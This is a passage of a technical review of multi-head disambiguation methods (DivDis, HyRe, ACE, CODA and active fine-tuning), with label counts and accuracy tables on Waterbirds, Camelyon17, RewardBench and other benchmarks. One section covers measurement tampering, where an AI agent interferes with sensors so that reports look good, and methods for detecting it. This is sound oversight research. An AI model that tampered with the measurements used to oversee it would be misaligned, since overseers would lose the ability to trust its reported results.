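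Variation may not be sufficient either. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume, then in some cases an exhaustive search could find the intended features from a reasonable amount of data but no efficient algorithm could. On artificial data, the best efficient method they tried needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. These cases are deliberately difficult, but they show that training can miss an intended rule even when the data are sufficient to identify it.

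### Too few labels or no good head

In CelebA-CC-2, the label is "attractive" and the spurious feature is smiling. If selection with 15 labels picks the worse head a quarter of the time, and that head's error is six percentage points higher, selection mistakes add about 1.5 points to the average error. The chosen head's average error was about 20%, so most of it would remain even with perfect selection. Some of that error may come from the inconsistent "attractive" labels rather than the heads.

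The labels used for selection cannot reliably show that the intended classifier is missing from the heads. With two heads and a yes-or-no label, the heads agree on any image they both get wrong, so those images never appear among the disagreement points. In the toy problem at a disagreement rate of 1, the second head matches the label on every disagreement point and looks perfect, but it still makes mistakes on points that the first head also gets wrong.

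Checking coverage requires labels on some randomly chosen images. With 30 labels, a head that is 95% accurate makes 1.5 mistakes on average, and one that is 75% accurate makes 7.5. Accepting any head with at most three mistakes would wrongly reject the 95% head about 6% of the time and accept the 75% head about 4% of the time. But 30 images are too few to check accuracy on a rare group. About 11% of the Waterbirds pool shows waterbirds on land, so a random sample of 30 would contain only three or four of them.

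If the better of two heads is easy to identify but fails this check, more selection labels will not help. The user needs to train different heads, perhaps with another network or a more varied pool. If the heads are accurate enough but their scores are close, more labels can improve the choice, although choosing the worse one may then make little difference.

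## Label counts in tasks with many possible explanations

The benchmarks were built with two competing features, but in data such as hospital tissue slides or people's preferences between chatbot answers, the number of possible explanations is unknown. Experiments on such data show how selection works under these conditions, though few report label counts directly comparable with those from the benchmarks.

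### Tissue images from an unseen hospital

In Camelyon17, a classifier decides whether a small image of lymph node tissue contains a tumour. The test images come from a hospital with no images in the source data. Lee and colleagues gave DivDis 600,030 unlabelled images from outside the source hospitals, and it reached 90.4% accuracy on the test images. Of five other methods that use unlabelled images, NoisyStudent did best at 86.7%, and the other four ranged from 67.7% to 77.9%.

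DivDis uses two heads and 16 actively queried labels unless the paper states otherwise, and it doesn't for Camelyon17, so those defaults apply there. The paper doesn't report which features either head relied on or the accuracy of the head that wasn't selected, so the accuracy gap between the two is unknown.

If the other head was far worse, those labels were essential. But if the other head reached 88% accuracy and the two disagreed on a tenth of the images, each label would favour the better head only 62% of the time, and labels for 15 random disagreement points would pick the wrong head about 17% of the time. That would lower average accuracy by only 0.4 points, so DivDis could score about 90% almost regardless of which head the labels favoured.

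The labels may also not have come from the test hospital, because the pool was the benchmark's unlabelled validation set, and Camelyon17's validation and test images come from different hospitals. If so, selection worked only to the extent that the same head was better at both hospitals.

### Chest X-rays with and without a drain

For the chest X-ray task, Lee and colleagues used 16 labels to choose between two heads, hoping that one would respond to treatment drains and the other to lungs. They compared DivDis with ordinary training and with pseudo-labelling, which trains a network on its own predictions for unlabelled images.

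| Method | Accuracy | AUC, all patients | AUC, disease with drain | AUC, disease without drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.3% | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 89.8% | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 93.4% | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

The improvement from 0.717 to 0.737 is larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.005 for these two methods. But the chosen head still did much better on patients with drains than on those without. DivDis reduced the difference by about an eighth, from 0.187 to 0.165.

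A classifier that detected only drains would score about 0.5 on patients without them. An ordinarily trained classifier scored 0.717, so it must have learned something about lungs. In Waterbirds-CC, by contrast, ordinary training produced a classifier that relied almost entirely on the background. The source X-rays include untreated patients, so a pure drain detector could not have fitted all the labels. The two DivDis heads may therefore have been different mixtures of the same features.

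Accuracy rose by five points while the overall AUC barely changed. AUC does not depend on the threshold a classifier uses to separate "disease" from "no disease", so much of the accuracy gain probably came from a better threshold. The 16 labels were used to count each head's correct answers, so they could also have favoured the head with the better threshold over the one that ranked patients better. The paper does not report accuracy or AUC for the rejected head.

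### A hundred heads and a weighted vote

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, usually so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the one they prefer. People want different things, so many explanations can fit their pooled preferences, and the intended one depends on the user.

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents HyRe, a method that adapts a reward model to a user or task with a few labelled pairs. Yoonho Lee is the first author of both this paper and the DivDis paper, but HyRe and DivDis train heads and use labels differently.

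HyRe attaches 100 small heads to one pretrained network, adding only 0.03% to the size of a model with two billion parameters. Each head's prediction is the sum of a fixed, random part and a trainable part. On the source data, the trainable part learns to compensate for the random part. On unfamiliar inputs, it compensates imperfectly and in a different way for each head, so the heads' predictions diverge. Training uses no target pool or disagreement loss.

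Lee and colleagues found in early experiments that explicit disagreement losses often produced diverse but inaccurate heads. They found random parts more reliable, though there is no general guarantee that the heads will stay different.

HyRe then gives every head a weight instead of choosing one. If L_k is the number of labelled pairs that head k gets wrong, its weight is

w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j),

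and the final prediction for an input x is Σ_k w_k f_k(x). With no labels, all the weights are equal. Each mistake then divides a head's weight, relative to the others, by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose three heads have judged five labelled pairs. For a new pair, each gives a probability that the first answer is better:

| Head | Mistakes | exp(−mistakes) | Weight | Probability for the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
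| A | 0 | 1.000 | 70.5% | 0.45 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 25.9% | 0.90 |
| C | 3 | 0.050 | 3.5% | 0.90 |

DivDis would keep head A and predict that the second answer is better. HyRe's weighted average is 0.58, so it predicts that the first is better. Head A has the largest weight, but it predicts the second answer only slightly, while the other two heads strongly predict the first.

This is a generalised Bayesian update, which revises beliefs as evidence arrives and can use any measure of error. It matches the ordinary Bayesian rule if one head is correct and each label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. A single label is therefore fairly weak evidence in HyRe.

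Lee and colleagues tested this caution by dividing the number of mistakes by a "temperature" before calculating the weights. At a temperature of 0.01, nearly all the weight goes to the heads with the fewest mistakes, much as in DivDis. Average accuracy was then 92.9% with either one label or 20. At the normal temperature of 1, it rose from 92.7% with one label to 93.7% with 20. With many imperfect heads, averaging the plausible ones made better use of extra labels than relying on those with the fewest mistakes.

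Counting mistakes also worked better than cross-entropy, which has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error. On a dataset of questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer, ten labels gave 71.3% accuracy with the mistake count and 62.3% with cross-entropy.

### HyRe with one, five and ten labels

RewardBench is a suite of 27 preference datasets that cover chat, safety and reasoning. The table shows HyRe's overall accuracy with three reward models from 2024. The label counts are per dataset. The last column shows oracle selection, which uses the test labels to pick the best single head.

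| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best single head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 96.4% |

Lee and colleagues say one to five labels are enough to surpass the best reward models of the same size. This holds for five labels, but on Gemma 2 the margin was only 0.1 points, and one label left the model about two points worse than the original. Five labels for each of 27 datasets total 135 for the whole suite.

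The improvement was also uneven. On the harder chat questions, HyRe scored 72.5% with five labels and 74.7% with ten, both below the original Gemma 2 model's 77.2%.

In all three cases, the best single head was 1.4 to 2.1 points more accurate than HyRe with ten labels. So good heads were available, but ten labels were too few to make full use of them. Some of these datasets have fewer than 100 examples, though, so part of the best head's lead may be luck.

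Training more heads helped here, although it mostly did not in the DivDis experiments. With 20 labels, average accuracy on a group of RewardBench datasets rose from 90.9% with five heads to 93.7% with 100, and most of the gain came by 25 heads. HyRe reached this accuracy without identifying one intended classifier, since after the 20 labels it still spread its weight as widely as if it were using about 43 heads equally.

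A larger test covered 32 personalisation tasks. It combined RewardBench datasets with explanations for five levels of education, preferences of ten invented people, and human judgements of whether answers are helpful or harmless. Lee and colleagues report a 20% improvement in accuracy but don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. HyRe overtook the original reward model after a few labels per task.

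GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and the preference pairs came from scoring how well each explanation suited each level, so many of these labels did not come from the users they were meant to represent. One of the ten invented people is a one-year-old boy, whose preferences between chatbot answers are hard to interpret. The tests show that HyRe can adapt to different preferences, but they are weaker evidence that five answers from a real person would be enough.

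### Helpful and harmless preferences

Lee and colleagues tested two conflicting preferences, one for helpful answers and one for harmless answers. They adapted the same heads to each preference and compared them with reward models fine-tuned (trained further) on the full training set for that preference.

| Model | Accuracy on helpful | Accuracy on harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 68.0% | 52.2% |
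| Heads with equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| HyRe adapted to helpful | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| HyRe adapted to harmless | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on helpful | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmless | 32.1% | 73.3% |

Adapting to helpful answers recovered what the heads had lost compared with the original model and added 0.4 points. Adapting to harmless answers gained 5.5 points over the original but was still almost 16 points below fine-tuning. The paper gives no label count for this table, but its default is 32 actively queried labels.

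Fine-tuning made each model much worse than chance on the opposite preference, while HyRe changed both scores moderately. Lee and colleagues' claim that HyRe keeps or slightly improves accuracy on the other preference holds when it adapts to helpful answers. Adapting to harmless answers, however, lowered accuracy on helpful ones by about two points from the equal-weight starting point.

In a separate test, accuracy depended heavily on which dataset the labels came from. Adapting only to a safety dataset gave 72.6% accuracy on a mathematics dataset. When a tenth of the adaptation examples came from the mathematics dataset, accuracy there rose to 98.9%, close to the 99.7% from mathematics examples alone, while accuracy on the safety data fell by less than two percentage points. A few labels can have a large effect when the heads differ sharply on a task and some already do it well.

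### Active queries and fine-tuning

The appendix to the HyRe paper compares random querying with two kinds of active querying. Entropy querying labels the input on which the weighted average is least certain. BALD, a criterion from Bayesian active learning, subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual heads:

BALD(x) = H( Σ_k w_k f_k(x) ) − Σ_k w_k H( f_k(x) ),

where H is entropy, which is highest when a prediction is evenly split. If two equally weighted heads both give a probability of 0.5, their average is uncertain but BALD is zero, because they do not disagree. If they give 0.98 and 0.03, the average is about as uncertain as before, but BALD is 0.58. HyRe recalculates the scores after every label, so it avoids the DivDis problem of querying many points that split the heads in the same way.

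| Querying on RewardBench | 0 labels | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.4% | 85.3% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| Entropy | 84.4% | 84.3% | 86.7% | 87.5% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| BALD | 84.4% | 84.3% | 87.1% | 87.8% | 88.6% | 89.0% |

Random querying was better by a point with one label, while active querying was better by at most about a point with 20 or more. Even entropy querying needed more than 20 labels to match random querying with 40, so it saved fewer than half the labels. On MNIST-CIFAR, active querying reduced the number of labels DivDis needed from about 32 to one.

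The number of heads may explain the difference. When there are only two, a label doesn't help choose between them if they agree. On RewardBench, an average head disagreed with the combined prediction on 19% of pairs. Among 100 heads, some will therefore usually disagree about any given pair, so labeling a random pair gives useful information.

Lee and colleagues also compared HyRe with fine-tuning on an artificial task. The source data filled two opposite corners of a five-dimensional cube, and the target used the whole cube with a randomly chosen flat boundary. HyRe did better with few labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number of labels grew. They repeated the comparison on Camelyon17 with 4, 8, 16 and 32 labels. HyRe did better with 4 and 8, but fine-tuning was ahead at 32. HyRe only reweights existing heads, so it is limited to combinations of them, while fine-tuning can learn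 a new rule once it has enough examples.

### Where reweighting did not help

In the full Camelyon17 comparison, HyRe raised accuracy from 71.5% with equal weights to 75.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. DivDis reached 90.4% with far fewer heads. This isn't a controlled comparison because the training setups differ, and DivDis also used a large unlabelled pool that HyRe didn't.

Camelyon17 belongs to WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the data change between training and use. On four others, reweighting had almost no effect:

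| Dataset | Task | Score | Equal weights | HyRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Amazon | Star ratings of reviews | 10th-percentile accuracy | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Worst-region accuracy | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| iWildCam | Animals in camera-trap photographs | Macro F1 | 30.9 | 31.0 |

Macro F1 accounts for both missed animals and false alarms, and weights every species equally. Lee and colleagues suggest that these shifts involve changes in the inputs rather than differences in preference, so the heads may not cover the required behaviour. If they don't, more labels would not help.

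The paper's appendix offers a different explanation, that some natural shifts may leave the task no more ambiguous than it was in the source data. The heads would then have no important disagreement to resolve. The best single head's accuracy on each dataset would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports results only for the combined predictions. If one head were much more accurate than the combined predictions, that would support neither explanation and would suggest that the weighting had missed that head.

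### Choosing a head without target labels

In measurement tampering problems, knowledge of the task can replace selection labels. For example, sensors might report whether a diamond is still in a vault, but an AI agent can interfere with them. A classifier trained on the sensors' reports could learn to predict whether the diamond is still in the vault, or only whether the sensors will report that it is.

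Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two datasets from a benchmark for this problem, *Diamond in a Vault* and *Generated Stories*. The source data were trusted examples, whose measurements are always accurate and can serve as labels. About 10% of the untrusted examples looked good only because of tampering. ACE and DivDis treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled, although these also came with measurements.

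Both methods trained two heads, one meant to follow the real outcome and the other the measurements. Agents in this benchmark never tamper when the outcome is good, so the two rules can disagree only when the outcome is bad and the measurements are good. Daniels and colleagues trained ACE's heads to disagree only in that direction. The intended head is therefore the one that predicts "bad" on the disagreements, and they selected it without any target labels.

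Each method was scored on how well it separated real good outcomes from fake ones, averaged over eight runs. ACE did better than DivDis on both datasets, and each did better than two simple baselines. The best method was a detector trained to recognise untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other, a sign of incomplete tampering. It reached an AUC of 0.961 on *Generated Stories* and 0.985 on *Diamond in a Vault*, where ACE came within 0.01 of it.

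That detector depends on agents sometimes failing to alter every measurement. ACE doesn't, so it could be useful against an agent that always alters all of them. However, the untrusted examples are harder than the trusted ones, and Daniels and colleagues warn that the heads might learn to disagree because of difficulty instead of tampering. The one-way disagreement identifies which head should be the intended classifier, but it cannot show that this head has learned the right rule.

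### Using labels to train one classifier

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, also use labels to resolve ambiguity, but with a single pretrained model instead of a set of heads. They fine-tune the model on a small set of examples, request labels for the inputs it is least confident about, and fine-tune it again with those labels added.

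The Waterbirds experiment started with 40 labelled images and added 320, five at a time. Compared with random querying, letting the model choose which images to label raised average accuracy on the balanced validation set by 11 points, and accuracy on birds against the wrong background by 25 points. It matched random querying's final accuracy with a fifth as many labels, roughly 70 instead of 360. The model selected many more mismatched images than their share of the pool, although it had no background labels.

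The other datasets were less favourable. Treeperson asks whether a photograph contains a person, when most training photographs with people also contain buildings and most without people contain trees. These are real photographs, not composites. Active querying saved labels on all three of the other main datasets, but the accuracy gain varied:

| Dataset | Total labels | Accuracy gain over random querying | Reduction in labels for the same accuracy |
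|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 360 | 11 points | 5 times |
| Treeperson | 360 | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| iWildCam | 1,638 | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Amazon | 100 | 1 point | 1.3 times |

Tamkin and colleagues found that active querying gave no benefit, or did harm, when the network had no pretraining. Even with pretraining, it did no better than random querying on Camelyon17 and FMoW, perhaps because tissue and satellite images differ so much from the pretraining photographs. When the researchers varied the share of mismatched Waterbirds images in the training data, active querying had the largest advantage where those images were rarest.

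The 360 Waterbirds labels are not directly comparable with the 16 in DivDis, because the 360 include all the bird labels used for fine-tuning, while DivDis also starts with more than 4,500 labelled source images. Choosing a head takes far fewer new labels if those source labels already exist, but actively training one model could take far fewer in total if everything has to be labelled from the beginning. Both methods need mismatched birds in the pool.

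### Choosing among many existing models

Active model selection aims to find which of a collection of finished models works best on new data. The models may come from different developers, so there is no reason to expect a fixed number of explanations. Kay and colleagues report that earlier methods often needed several hundred to several thousand labels. Their method, CODA, usually needs far fewer.

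CODA gets more information from each label by keeping a separate record of every model's mistakes on every class. It works in four steps:

1. It adds up all the models' predictions to get a provisional label for each input, then uses these labels to estimate how often each model confuses one class with another.
2. From these estimates, it calculates the probability that each model is the most accurate.
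3. For every unlabelled input, it works out how much each possible answer would change those probabilities, and requests the label with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.
4. It updates the models' records with the true label and repeats the process from the second step.

Suppose two models are equally likely to be best, so there is one bit of uncertainty. If labelling an input would make one of them 80% likely to be best, whichever label came back, 0.72 bits would remain and the expected gain would be 0.28 bits. Labelling an input on which both models make the same prediction would usually gain much less.

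Model Selector, by Okanovic and colleagues, is the main earlier method in this comparison. It reduced the number of labels needed to find the best model by up to 94% compared with its strongest competitor, and by up to 72% for finding a model within one point of the best. After a model makes a correct prediction, Model Selector multiplies that model's probability by (1 − ε)/ε, then rescales all the probabilities. When ε is about 0.27, this is the same as HyRe's rule. Model Selector uses the resulting probabilities to choose one model, while HyRe uses them to combine the models.

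Kay and colleagues report that their method, CODA, did better than earlier methods on 18 of 26 tasks and reduced the number of labels needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method. Much of CODA's advantage comes from its starting estimates, which assume that the majority of models is a useful guide. This could be a poor assumption for an ensemble trained to disagree. If three heads use the background and one recognises birds, the provisional labels will follow the background, and CODA will begin by favouring the wrong heads. True labels can correct this, but only once they outweigh the misleading starting estimates.

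### Candidates, accuracy gaps and queries

These experiments use labels for different purposes, so the counts in the table are not a ranking of methods.

| Experiment | Candidates | Accuracy gap | Kind of query | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis on Camelyon17 | 2, by default | Not reported | Active, by default | 16, by default |
| DivDis on chest X-rays | 2 | Not reported | Active | 16 |
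| HyRe on RewardBench | 100 | 73 points from worst to best head, on average; best two not reported | Random and active | 1 to 40 per dataset |
| ACE on measurement tampering | 2 | Not reported | None; direction of disagreement known | 0 for selection |
| Fine-tuning on Waterbirds | 1 model | Does not apply | Active | 360, all for training |
| CODA | 9 to 240 | Chosen model within one point of the best | Active, updated after each label | Under 25 on over half of tasks; under 100 on over 80% |

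The number of labels needed depends on more than the number of candidates. CODA often needed few labels for large collections because a near-best model was good enough and the models' predictions provided a starting estimate. ACE needed no labels to choose between two heads because the task had a known asymmetry.

The number of labels needed depends on the goal, and HyRe is the clearest example. By the bound in Proposition 1, about 41,000 random labels are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, choosing one of 100 heads that is within two points of the best. On RewardBench, with ten labels per dataset, HyRe's weighted predictions came within about two points of the best head on average. The bound covers the worst case and requires choosing one head, whereas HyRe can predict well while dozens of heads remain plausible.
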